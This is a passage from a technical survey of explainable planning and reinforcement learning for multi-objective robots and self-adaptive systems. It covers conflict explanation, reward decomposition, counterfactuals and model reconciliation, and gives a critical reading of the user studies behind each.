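Roijers also describes a more efficient way to choose which weights to try. The software finds the best plan for each extreme weighting, then tries the weight at which those two plans tie. In the example, they tie at w = 0.5, where both score 5. If the planner finds nothing better there, the search can stop after three runs with a guarantee that it has missed no plan that weights could select. Trying evenly spaced weights doesn't guarantee this, because a plan that is best only in a narrow range of weights can fall between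 two samples.

Setting a limit on one attribute can find the middle plan when weights cannot. Starting from the plan with ten minutes of delay, someone could ask for the least disturbing plan with at most six minutes. Sukkerd and colleagues search for alternatives this way, so their method could show a user this compromise.

### Finding out which wishes conflict

People often state what they want as limits ("be there by ten", "stay out of the lab"), and software can check whether those limits are compatible. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (2020), by Eifler and others, introduced a way to do this for planning without uncertainty. The user lists properties that a plan could have, and the software works out which of them exclude each other. When the user asks why a plan lacks some property, the software shows what they would have to give up to get it. *Plan-Space Explanation via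 Plan-Property Dependencies*, from the same year, made the computation much faster and allowed wishes about the order of events, such as shopping before sport.

In one of the team's later examples, a parent with a car wants to take a friend to the sports centre, a child to a music lesson and Grandma to the supermarket in one afternoon. Suppose there is time for any two of these trips but not all three. The three wishes form a minimal unsolvable subset, because no plan satisfies them all but dropping any one makes the rest possible. If the parent also wanted to do sport, the four wishes would still be unsolvable but no longer minimal. Reporting all four as the conflict could mislead the parent into thinking that giving up sport might help, whereas dropping any wish in a minimal conflict does resolve that conflict.

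Under uncertainty, a policy may grant a wish on one run and not on the next. Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, therefore attach a threshold to every wish. ("SSP" stands for stochastic shortest path, a kind of MDP in which the system has to reach a goal.) A wish can concern the probability of an outcome or an expected total. A policy π satisfies it if

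P(outcome | π) ≥ α or J(π) ≤ β

where the user sets α or β. Examples would be "avoid storms with a probability of at least 0.75" and "take at most five minutes on average".

One example is an aircraft on a small grid. Each move takes one unit of time and has a one-in-five chance of drifting to the square left of the intended one. The pilot wants to avoid both thunderstorms and heavy traffic on the way to the airport. Without drift, the direct route avoids the traffic but goes through a storm, and no route avoids both, so the two wishes conflict.

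With drift, the conflict becomes a matter of degree. No policy can be sure of avoiding the storms, because the wind may push the aircraft into one. The highest possible chance of avoiding them is about 0.78, and the policy that achieves it has only a 0.168 chance of avoiding heavy traffic. Another policy has a 0.752 chance of avoiding storms and a 0.36 chance of avoiding traffic. Over a thousand flights, the second policy would lead to about 28 more flights entering a storm and 192 more avoiding heavy traffic. Few pilots would guess that accepting a slightly higher risk of storms would more than double the chance of avoiding traffic.

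The software can also take time into account. The fastest policy takes 2.45 units on average. If the pilot insists on an average of at most three, there is no chance of avoiding the storms. With a limit of five, the highest possible chance is 0.752, so the policy with the 0.78 chance must take more than five units on average. Even with a limit of eight, a pilot who wants any chance of avoiding the storms can't have more than a 0.36 chance of avoiding traffic.

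These are the chances of fulfilling each wish separately. Since 0.752 and 0.36 add up to 1.112, at least 11% of flights under the second policy must avoid both hazards, but the exact share can't be calculated from these two numbers. A pilot who wants both on the same flight has to add "avoid storms and traffic" to the list as a separate wish.

The answers also depend on which thresholds people list. Suppose the pilot asks for at least a 0.75 chance of avoiding storms and at least a 0.5 chance of avoiding traffic. The software reports that the two conflict, but it doesn't show that 0.35 for traffic would have been possible unless that threshold is also on the list. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest listing several thresholds for the same wish. Under their adapted definition, a conflict is minimal if dropping any wish, or loosening it to a milder version on the list, makes the rest possible.

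### Why explaining can be harder than planning

Without uncertainty, a planner can find conflicts with a single search through the possible situations, and this search can handle problems about as large as ordinary optimal planning can. This no longer holds under uncertainty. A planner can still check a single wish by optimising for it alone and seeing whether the result meets the threshold, but the best policy for one wish may be terrible for another, so checking two wishes together means finding a single policy that meets both thresholds.

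Steinmetz and colleagues prove that this is harder than planning, unless the complexity classes EXP and NEXP turn out to be the same. Planning under uncertainty from a compact description is complete for EXP, so it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Deciding whether some policy satisfies two or more wishes is complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, though finding one may take longer. The extra difficulty arises because the policy is not allowed to choose at random. If random choices are allowed, an ordinary linear program can settle the question, and explaining stays in the same class as planning.

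A list of 15 wishes also has 32,768 subsets to check. The software can skip most of them because any set milder than a possible one is also possible, and any set stricter than an impossible one is also impossible.

Steinmetz and colleagues built two versions. One solves a new planning problem for each combination it needs to check. The other first computes the totals of all the Pareto-optimal policies, then checks each combination by looking up whether any of them meets the limits. To find those policies, it repeatedly searches for one that beats each policy already found on at least one objective. Given policies with totals (0, 10) and (10, 0), it would find (6, 6), which has fewer disturbances than the first and less delay than the second. This search also uses weights, but the added requirement lets it find compromises that weights alone would miss.

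They tested both on 1,047 problems, with half an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. The totals across all eleven types of problem are:

| Task | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary planning: find the best chance of reaching the goal | 921 |
| Explain conflicts, coin tosses allowed | 609 |
| Explain conflicts, no coin tosses, checking combinations | 497 |
| Explain conflicts, no coin tosses, all Pareto-optimal policies first | 355 |

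Most of the drop from 921 to 497 occurs even when coin tosses are allowed. In practice, then, the additional wishes are mainly what make explanations hard to compute, and the ban on coin tosses, which is responsible for the theoretical result, matters less. The search-and-rescue problems are an exception, since the software solved 67 of 75 with coin tosses and 36 without them.

Computing all the Pareto-optimal policies first was usually slower, and it failed on every search-and-rescue problem because there were too many nearly identical policies. Once the computation has finished, answering a question can take a fraction of a second. This could suit someone who wants to ask a series of questions, although the experiment did not measure that.

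One set of problems came from a real company that stores incoming parts in racks until its production lines need them. The wishes were to serve every line, leave racks empty and move parts between racks as little as possible. With three to six parts and two or three racks, checking combinations produced an explanation for 50 of the 90 problems. A working factory would presumably have many more parts. Steinmetz and colleagues did not test their explanations with people either, so the evidence on whether showing conflicts is helpful comes from the version without uncertainty.

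### Do people choose better when they know the conflicts?

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*) recruited people online for three planning tasks: the parent's afternoon (13 possible wishes, with 25 minimal conflicts among them), delivering packages by truck with limited fuel (15 wishes, 37 conflicts), and planning a Mars rover's work (14 wishes, 102 conflicts). They made most of the conflicts involve three or more wishes, because people easily spot and remember conflicts between two.

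Participants ticked the wishes they wanted to enforce, and the software computed a plan or reported that none existed. They could change the selection and try again, for up to about half an hour. Half of them could also ask questions. If they asked why the plan didn't include some wish, the software listed what they would have to give up for it, or reported that it could be added without giving anything up. If there was no plan, the software showed which of the selected wishes conflicted.

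Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and participants received £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 based on their best plan. Each task had 50 runs with questions and 50 without.

In the task of planning a parent's afternoon, people who could ask questions had better plans throughout (p = 0.01 after 9, 18 and 30 minutes). In the delivery task, the two groups did equally well at first, but from about 15 minutes on, those without explanations progressed significantly more slowly. In the rover task, people with explanations were slightly ahead early on, but the others caught up, and there was no significant difference by the end (p = 0.88).

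Eifler and colleagues think that the rover task required more experience with the tool. People who had already used the tool in another task did better on the rover task than newcomers. Among these experienced users, the gap between those with and without explanations was wider, but chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.40 at the end). A list of conflicts may simply be less helpful when it contains 102 of them. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier version of the study with 40 people per task, also found better trade-offs with explanations, particularly among returning participants.

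The design favours the explanations because the researchers excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and they could not apply the same test to the other group. People who ask questions may also try harder. This could account for some of the advantage, though it is hard to see why trying harder would help in two tasks and not in the third.

Eifler and colleagues used fixed points because their participants had no stake of their own in the rover or the packages. Participants therefore did not have to work out their own priorities, as with the dollar prices in the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues. But software could have computed the best plan directly from those points.

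People with access to the explanations rated their helpfulness at 6 out of 7 on average in every task. Participants without them had a chance to suggest explanations they would like. About 16% described something like the conflicts that the other group was getting, which suggests that this is a natural thing to ask for. Another 14% wanted to know about the rules of the task, such as whether a guitar can stay at the music lesson or whether one truck can leave a package for another to collect. A conflict between wishes follows from rules like these, but the explanation doesn't mention them. (Later work puts the same conflicts into a conversation.)

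### Choosing from the plans that remain

When two wishes conflict, someone still has to decide which one to give up. Developers usually decide this in advance by fixing the weights on the objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* objects that this moves responsibility for the trade-off from the people affected to the developer. The alternative is to compute a set of Pareto-optimal plans and let someone choose, but the set may be too large to look through, and each plan may take time to compute and assess.

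*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to narrow down the possible trade-offs. Its main example is brachytherapy, in which doctors treat a tumour with a radiation source placed inside the body. The doctor sets a target for each objective and a limit that the plan must respect. For example, a doctor might aim to cover more than 95% of the tumour and refuse to go below 90%, and aim to keep the dose to the bladder below 513 centigrays and refuse to exceed 601.

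The software shows a few Pareto-optimal plans, and the doctor responds by moving one target or limit. The software uses this change to update its estimates of the doctor's priorities, then shows a new selection. If the doctor tightens the bladder limit, for instance, plans close to the new limit become more relevant. A separate component searches just beyond the stated limits for plans that would be much better on some objective, so the doctor can be more confident of not having overlooked one.

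In a user study, 21 people used this method and others to choose AI-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colours. By the second round, this method offered them better options than comparing pairs or ranking a whole set (p = 0.05 for each). Its advantage over ranking only the best few was not quite significant. People trusted the method more and felt they could express their preferences better with it, but also found it more tiring. They rated its mental effort at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.25 to 3 for the other methods.

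The researchers also claim, partly from people's behavior, that the component that looks beyond the limits makes them more confident. Their measure simplifies to M_G/M, where M is the number of rounds a person completed and M_G is the round in which a good option first appeared. They reason that confident people stop soon after seeing a good option. But the score also rises when the good option takes longer to appear. A person who first sees one in round eight and stops at ten scores 0.8, while a person who sees one in round one and stops at two scores 0.5. The higher score with the component than without it (0.80 against 0.62) is therefore hard to interpret, and participants' own ratings of trust are better evidence.

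In the medical test, a specialist used each method to plan treatment for three past patients within 30 minutes. In one case, the specialist found a plan that covered 96.0% of the tumour with a bladder dose of 436.2 centigrays, better on both counts than the plan doctors had originally approved (95.6% and 457.8). When comparing pairs of plans instead, the specialist had trouble getting past 89.0% and 556.3. Because the test involved only one specialist and three patients, it mainly shows that the method can work in a problem with six objectives.

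Strict limits also have a drawback, because people don't always mean them. When the 20 people in the study by Zhang and colleagues chose travel plans for somebody else, they picked a plan that broke the traveller's stated conditions in 42 of 60 cases if it was better in something that mattered to the traveller, and in 11 of 60 if it was better only in something the traveller didn't care about. Software that treats every stated limit as strict would never have shown them the plan that most of them preferred. It would also report conflicts that the user could happily resolve by relaxing a limit slightly. This is a good reason to ask people for several thresholds, or for a target as well as a limit.

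Other recent systems are designed so that people don't have to give numbers. In *CRED* (2026), people watch pairs of robot routes and pick the one they prefer, and the software infers weights for route length and for the distance driven on grass, asphalt and other surfaces. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses similar comparisons but can first tell the person which aspect of the task the robot is uncertain about. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), 24 people looked at pictures of situations and described in their own words how fast the robot should go and how much distance it should keep. Language models turned the descriptions into rules and weights, and explained them.

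In that last study, participants judged the rules and the explanations, but the robot did not drive with the resulting weights. As the drones showed, a person can agree with a weight of 0.8 on survival and still be surprised when a drone dives.

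## Explaining controllers that learned their behaviour

Wohlrab and colleagues found the weight at which the drones dive by rerunning the planner with different weights. They could do this because the planner had a model, which a controller that learned its behaviour may not have.

In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the self-driving cars described earlier, a controller learns, over many thousands of attempts, to collect as much reward as possible, without anyone having to specify outcome probabilities first. Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022), in *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, explain that this appeals to developers because they often know, for instance, that switching on more features will slow a system down, but not by how much. A controller that learns while the system runs can discover the size of the effect. The learned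 policy takes over the analysing and planning in the loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing.

Newer controllers usually store what they have learned in a neural network, whose numbers mean nothing individually. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a character has to walk past a cliff without falling off. A reader can see that the controller has learned to avoid the edge if it keeps its experience in a table, but not from the numbers in a neural network that learned the same task.

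The objectives are also harder to find. The designer usually adds them into one reward before training, and the controller learns only from the sum, so the network does not have to represent time or privacy separately.

### Splitting the score by objective

Many learned controllers choose the action with the highest Q(s,a), their estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as usual. An engineer who sees values of −11 for one action and −9.5 for another knows that the controller will choose the second, but not why.

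Reward decomposition keeps the objectives apart. The designer gives the controller a separate reward for each objective, and it learns a separate Qᵢ for each. The total is then

Q(s,a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,a)

and the controller still picks the action with the highest total. According to Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, researchers first split rewards this way to speed up learning. Erwig and colleagues later used the parts as explanations.

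Suppose a delivery robot that has learned its behaviour comes to a junction where it can drive through a private office or go round it. In this example, one point equals one minute, and the numbers are negative because they are penalties.

| | Through the office | Round the office | Advantage of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Collisions | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Intrusiveness | −4 | 0 | +4 |
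| Total | −11 | **−9.5** | +1.5 |

The robot goes round. The rows show that it gives up three points for time, mostly to avoid disturbing someone. If the office is empty that day, intrusiveness shouldn't count, and driving through would be better by 2.5 points.

With ten objectives, a table like this would be tiring to read. Feit and colleagues suggest showing a minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest objectives needed to settle the choice. Here intrusiveness is enough, because its advantage of 4 outweighs the loss of 3 on time.

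The controller learns each part by comparing its estimate with what happens next. After a move, the training algorithm updates each part as follows:

Qᵢ(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Qᵢ(s,a) + α · (Rᵢ + γ · Qᵢ(s′,a′))

Rᵢ is the reward just received for objective i, s′ is the new state and a′ is the controller's next action. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Anderson and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.9. If the robot's estimate for time is −9, it loses 1 point for the move and the estimate from the next state is −7, the updated value would be −1 + 0.9 × (−7) = −7.3. The estimate moves a tenth of the way towards that value, from −9 to −8.83.

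The parts add up to the number the controller uses, so the decomposition explains its choice exactly. But each part is a forecast learned from experience, so it may not match what happens, and there is no readable model to check it against. Discounting also means that a point on the bar isn't quite a minute. With γ at 0.9, a minute lost ten moves from now counts as only about a third of a minute.

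Designers have to build in the decomposition before training. It also works only with controllers that learn Q-values, and some controllers learn which action to take without them.

### What people learned from a tank game

Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which a learned controller operates a tank and attacks one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The controller earns or loses points in six categories, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly ones.

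At each decision, participants predicted the target and then saw what the controller did. One group also saw the decomposed rewards as bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect an estimate. To make the maps, the software changed one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%, and measured how much each Qᵢ changed. The maps accurately record the effects of these changes, but they don't show how several properties work together.

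At the end, participants described how the controller made its decisions. The researchers marked the descriptions against four basic facts about the controller, such as that it tried to maximise its score, and gave small bonuses and deductions for other points.

| Comparison of descriptions | Better group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | Both | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | Saw bars | 0.012 |
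| Everyone who saw maps against everyone who did not | Saw maps | 0.086 |

Only the group given both explanations did significantly better than the group given neither. The published analysis of variance implies a gap of about 23 points on a scale where the four basic facts earn 100. The gap is substantial, although individual scores varied widely.

The bars also helped some people notice a flaw. During training, the controller sometimes attacked at random to discover new tactics, and some of those attacks hit friendly forts. Its estimates therefore included a penalty for future accidents of this kind. The random attacks stopped after training, but the penalty remained, even in the estimates for attacks on enemies. This flaw, which Anderson and colleagues call paranoia, was hard to spot from behaviour because the controller never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option.

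Eight people described the paranoia, and all eight had seen the bars. Roughly half the participants saw the bars, so if they made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. But the researchers looked for 18 features in the descriptions and singled out four, so the chance of finding a pattern this strong in at least one of them was higher. The result is still useful for engineers, because the bars accurately displayed a wrong forecast and so exposed the error. The maps seem instead to have helped people notice that the controller behaved differently when its tank was nearly destroyed, since 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen the maps.

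Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. On three of the 14 decisions, people given both explanations were the least accurate and people given neither were the most accurate. Some people with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while someone with neither could correctly guess that the tank would attack the weakest enemy. On four other decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right. No group improved as the session went on.

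The bars helped most where the controller behaved oddly. It ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, presumably because none of its six reward categories was for tanks. In all three situations with an enemy tank, people who had seen bars predicted better than those who had not. In one of these situations, though, only 19 people were right, 13 of whom had seen bars.

People who saw bars rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007). Seeing both added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a shorter account of the same experiment, reports that people with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions. An operator watching several robots would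 have far less, so the bars look better suited to engineers.

### Finding the moments worth explaining

The participants in the tank game went through every decision, but a self-adaptive system may make tens of thousands, and an engineer can't study the bars for each one. Feit and colleagues therefore built XRL-DINE, a tool that combines reward decomposition with a way of picking out important moments.

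They demonstrated it on a simulated web application, which has no physical equipment but does have competing objectives. The controller can add or remove servers. It can also turn a "dimmer" up or down to set how many visitors get optional content, such as recommendations, which brings in revenue but takes computing power. The reward is

R = 4 · satisfaction + 2 · revenue + 1 · costs

where the costs are negative. The researchers chose the weights by experiment, partly to make sure that no objective drowned out the others.

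XRL-DINE flags a decision that goes strongly against at least one objective. This means that the controller did not choose the best action for that objective, and that the values of the possible actions for that objective differ by more than a set threshold. The software can then fill in a sentence explaining, for example, that adding a server would be better for revenue, but that making no change is currently more important for satisfaction. Depending on the threshold, it flags anything from almost no decisions to all of them.

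The idea of flagging came from *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019), which checked whether a controller took many different actions in the same situation. That check doesn't help with a trained controller of this type, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value and so would always look certain.

In the later user study, Metzger and colleagues renamed the flagged decisions "uncertain actions", which is misleading. The robot at the junction would lose three points for time by going round the office, whether the penalty for entering was 4 points or 40. XRL-DINE could flag the decision in both cases, even though a penalty of 40 would make the choice clear. The flag indicates a conflict between objectives, and an engineer has to compare the totals to see whether the controller nearly chose something else.

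A second feature marks high and low points. At a high point, every available action leads to a situation that the controller rates as worse, and at a low point every action leads to a better one. The controller never predicts the results of actions, so XRL-DINE predicts them with a second neural network, trained on records of past actions and their results. These marks are therefore approximate, whereas the flags and bars use the controller's own values.

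Raw Q-values can be large and nearly equal, so the bars also come in a relative form, which subtracts the worst action's value for each objective. For the robot at the junction, driving through the office would then score 3 for time, and going round would score 0.5 for collisions and 4 for intrusiveness. The gap between the two actions is still 1.5 points, but its sources are easier to see.

In the demonstration, the number of visitors rises. The controller turns the dimmer down to zero and reduces the number of servers from ten to eight, which gives up revenue but keeps pages fast and costs low. For a dozen steps, adding a server would be best for revenue, but the controller doesn't do it. At the last of these steps, doing nothing rates only slightly better than adding a server. Satisfaction contributes most to that choice but wouldn't have been enough without the small contribution from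 costs.

An engineer who would rather pay for another server can see from this that the weight on costs may be worth changing, but not exactly what would happen if it were changed. The parts were trained together, so the best action for revenue is the best next step only if the controller then returns to its usual compromise. A controller with different weights might behave differently after that step, and the engineer would have to retrain it to find out.

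### The study with 54 software engineers

Metzger and colleagues gave 54 people the dashboard for 21 steps of this simulation, along with eight multiple-choice tasks. Some tasks were about why the system was in a certain state, some about why the controller had chosen one action over another, and some about which objectives it was pursuing. Participants didn't see the reward formula, so they had to work out from the dashboard which objective counted most.

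Participants got 76% of the answers right, compared with an expected 21% from guessing. Accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 61% to 94%, and a third of the participants got everything right. Tasks took 1 minute 17 seconds on average. Participants completed 0.67 tasks correctly per minute, which is about a minute and a half per correct task, not two-thirds of a minute as the paper mistakenly states.

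The study compared participants' answers with guessing, which is a low standard. It had no control group because the researchers thought people without the dashboard would have no realistic chance of answering correctly. But the dashboard also contains ordinary graphs of visitor numbers, actions and rewards, and some participants may have answered from those alone. A fairer comparison would give one group the graphs without the explanations. The journal version, published by Metzger and colleagues in 2024, reports a study of 73 engineers that added a control group without XRL-DINE and asked participants how confident they were in their answers.

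The sample of 54 was also mostly academic, with 82% students and researchers and 11% working in industry. Only 22 participants answered all the comprehension questions about the introduction correctly, and these 22 got 82% of the tasks right.

About 64% of responses to statements about the dashboard's usefulness were favourable and 15% were unfavourable. For ease of use, 53% were favourable and 28% were unfavourable. Several people criticised the graphics, and nearly a third had trouble learning to operate the dashboard. Metzger and colleagues suggested adding a chatbot. The next section covers chatbots that explain learned controllers.

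### Retraining without one kind of behaviour

XRL-DINE explains one decision at a time, even with the most important moments flagged. But a walking robot's stride consists of many small movements that make sense only together. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to explain such stretches of behaviour by measuring how performance on each objective changes when a controller learns without those stretches.

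One method explains a controller that takes the user's weights for the objectives as an input. It records the controller at one setting of the weights, cuts the recordings into pieces of 20 steps, and groups similar pieces into clusters. It then trains a smaller controller to imitate the original from all the recordings, and another for each cluster, with that cluster left out. If an imitator trained without a certain kind of stride moves more slowly, that stride presumably helped with speed.

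For each objective i, they calculate the relative loss

ΔRᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ′) / Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the total reward of the imitator trained on everything and Rᵢ′ that of the imitator trained without the cluster. A negative loss is a gain. Their score for a cluster's effect on the trade-off between two objectives should be

|w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

but the paper prints ΔR₁ in both places. That must be a misprint, because with equal weights the printed formula always gives zero, while the paper's own tables contain scores well above zero. The score is meant to pick out clusters whose removal helps one objective and hurts the other. If both get worse together, the cause might simply be poor training data. But the score is low in that case only if the two weighted losses are similar. For a simulated four-legged robot with three-quarters of the weight on its second objective, leaving out one cluster cut the two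 rewards by 15% and 61%, and this gave the highest score of any cluster for that robot (0.418).

One test used a simulated two-legged running robot that has to balance speed against energy saving. With equal weights, the total rewards were:

| Imitator | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
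| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Leaving out cluster 0 raised the reward for speed by 34% and lowered the reward for saving energy by 15%, so the behaviour in it seems to save energy but slow the robot down. On video, the robot took small, slow hops in cluster 0, which is consistent with this. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly reverses this result.) The evidence for cluster 1 is less consistent, because the researchers describe its strides as long and fast, yet leaving it out also made the robot faster.

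The corrected formula gives cluster 0 a score of 0.244, but the paper reports 0.488, which is the unweighted difference between the two losses. Most of the published scores for the other two simulated robots match the corrected formula, so scores aren't comparable between robots.

TREX is the least direct of these methods because it measures imitators instead of the controller. With equal weights, the running robot's imitator earned about 10% less for speed than the original controller. For a simulated swimming robot with a quarter of the weight on speed, the imitator earned 36% more. That difference is larger than the effect of leaving out any cluster, and the tables don't show how much results would vary if the same imitator were trained twice. Leaving out a cluster also has little effect at some settings. With three-quarters of the weight on speed, leaving out any one cluster changed the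 running robot's rewards by less than 5%.

Rajapakse and colleagues didn't test TREX on people. A user would have to watch clips from each cluster and decide what behaviour they show, so how well people do this would be worth testing as well as the scores.

### What would have to differ

Counterfactual explanations describe what circumstances would have led the controller to act differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that generates these explanations, and demonstrates it on a simulated bike-sharing scheme.

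The scheme has five stations. At each step, the controller moves up to ten bikes from one station to another, using 38 pieces of information such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. Its reward merges two objectives:

R = −100 · shortage − 0.01 · bikes moved

One missing bike is therefore as bad as moving 10,000 bikes. The controller learned its policy by a method that doesn't rely on Q-values for each action, so the decomposition in the tank game would not work on it directly. EARL only needs a way to find out what the controller would do in a given situation.

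Suppose the controller moves eight bikes from station 2 to station 4. The EARL library looks for a similar situation in which the controller would do something else, perhaps one where station 4 already has plenty of bikes. It offers four methods for this. GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network on past data to generate such situations. The three versions of RACCER use a simulator to search for situations that the scheme could actually reach, favouring those that are only a few actions away, likely under the controller's normal behaviour and not too dependent on chance. RACCER-Advance searches possible futures, while RACCER-Rewind goes back to an earlier point and searches for other ways events could have gone.

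Gajcin and colleagues tested all four methods on 100 situations in which the choice of action made a large difference. Each found an explanation for 99% of them.

| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible explanations | Share of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 0.00073 seconds | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER with tree search | 191.2 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 34.8 seconds | 100% | 57% |
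| RACCER-Rewind | 70.7 seconds | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL generates an explanation in less than a millisecond, but only after about 16 hours of training. The other methods need no training and take between 35 seconds and just over three minutes. That delay may be acceptable to an engineer investigating a complaint, but not to an operator who has to decide whether to intervene.

An explanation counted as plausible if it met three conditions, such as that no station held more bikes than it had room for. Almost a fifth of the situations that GANterfactual-RL generated failed this fairly easy test. RACCER's situations always passed, since they came from the simulator. RACCER also checks each situation against the controller, so its explanations are correct about what the controller would do there, at least as far as the simulator is accurate, but they don't show which objective made the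 controller act differently.

They may also be hard to use. Even the version of RACCER that changed the fewest features altered 31% of them, or about 12 of the 38. A person who learns that the controller would have acted differently if a dozen features had been different still doesn't know which of them mattered. The test also counted any change of action as a success, so moving seven bikes instead of eight would have been enough.

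Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how useful the explanations are to end users. They cite earlier experiments in which counterfactuals helped people understand learned controllers, but researchers had so far applied the technique only to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

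## Answering questions and correcting mistaken beliefs

The EARL library automatically selects which other situation to describe, but people often have their own questions, like the user who wonders why the delivery robot never goes past the kitchen. To answer, the software has to work out what would happen if the robot followed the user's suggestion. The answer can reveal that the user was mistaken about the building or that the robot's plan was wrong for the user.

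### Turning a question into a planning problem

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) treat a why-not question as a new planning problem. The software adds the user's suggestion to the planner's model as a constraint. The same planner solves the altered problem, and the user compares the new plan with the original. They can then ask about the new plan, which adds another constraint, and continue until they are satisfied with an explanation or a plan.

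For the planners that Zhao and Sukkerd had in mind, which act under uncertainty, a suggestion has to become a condition on the whole policy. "Go past the kitchen" could mean that the robot passes the kitchen on every run:

P(passes the kitchen | π) = 1

The planner then has to keep track of whether the robot has already been there, which doubles the number of states.

In an invented example, a robot counts each minute as 1, each expected collision as 10 and each point of intrusiveness as 1, and it proposes a ten-minute route. The user asks in turn why it doesn't go past the kitchen, through the print room, or through a private office.

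| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Intrusiveness | Cost with the robot's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | **11** |
| Past the kitchen | 12 | 0.4 | 0 | 16 |
| Through the print room | no plan | no plan | no plan | no plan |
| Through the office | 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 13 |

The kitchen route, which the automatic search for alternatives would never have shown, is slower and riskier, so the user drops the idea. No policy gets the robot to its destination through the print room. The office route saves four minutes but disturbs someone. However, the office is the user's own and they don't mind the robot, so for them this route has a cost of 7, compared with 11 for the robot's plan. They keep the constraint and send the robot through the office.

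A comparison can still mislead because, as *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) points out, the new plan may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the question. For example, if two ways round the last corner are equally good, the planner might pick one in the first plan and the other in the second, and the user could spend time trying to work out how the corner relates to the kitchen. For a long plan, the user would also need a summary of the important differences.

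The user and the planner also need a shared vocabulary. For example, a user can't add a constraint about the kitchen if the robot's map doesn't label it. Because the method treats the planner as a black box, it can't answer questions about how the planner searches.

To find out what people ask, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and the researchers classed about 90% of the 168 as contrastive. The largest group (75 questions) asked why a certain action was in the plan, which the researchers took to mean "rather than not being used". That reading is reasonable, but the person asking may have had another alternative in mind, as with the question about Elizabeth's door.

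The questions also change as people get to know a system. When engineers automated a drilling process, users first asked general questions to check that the planner's model was right. Once they trusted it, they asked more about particular actions and their alternatives. All 15 participants in the study worked with a model they were supposed to know well, so newcomers might ask "how" and "what" more often.

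### Finding the smallest correction

The user who suggested the print room probably thought its far door was open. Saying "the far door is locked" would correct that belief, but listing the rejected routes would not. This approach is called model reconciliation. A plan looks wrong to someone because they believe something false about the system or its surroundings, so the explanation corrects that belief.

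*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) gives the definition. Let H be the person's idea of the robot's model, E a set of corrections to it, and C the cost of a plan according to the corrected version. An explanation is complete if the robot's plan π is then as cheap as any other plan:

C(π, H + E) = min C(π′, H + E)

where the minimum runs over every possible plan π′. The smallest E that achieves this is called a minimally complete explanation. Suppose the user's picture of the building has five mistakes, including the locked door and a sofa that someone has moved. If the user would agree with the robot's plan as soon as they knew about the door, the robot doesn't mention the sofa.

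Such a short explanation can cause confusion later. For example, the user may also think a side passage is blocked at the near end, when it is actually blocked at the far end. If the robot later mentions, while explaining another trip, that the near end is open, the user may wrongly conclude that the first plan was a mistake. The researchers therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the robot explains next.

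### Tests of model reconciliation with people

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) first tested whether people explain plans this way themselves. They asked 22 students to play a search-and-rescue robot and explain its route by marking corrections on a teammate's out-of-date map. Twelve students only had to make the plan look correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

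Many of the first twelve participants were unsure that corrections were enough and added notes. Some participants compared the route's cost with that of other routes. Similarly, in the delivery robot example, someone with a perfect map may still want to know how many minutes the robot added to its trip to avoid a collision.

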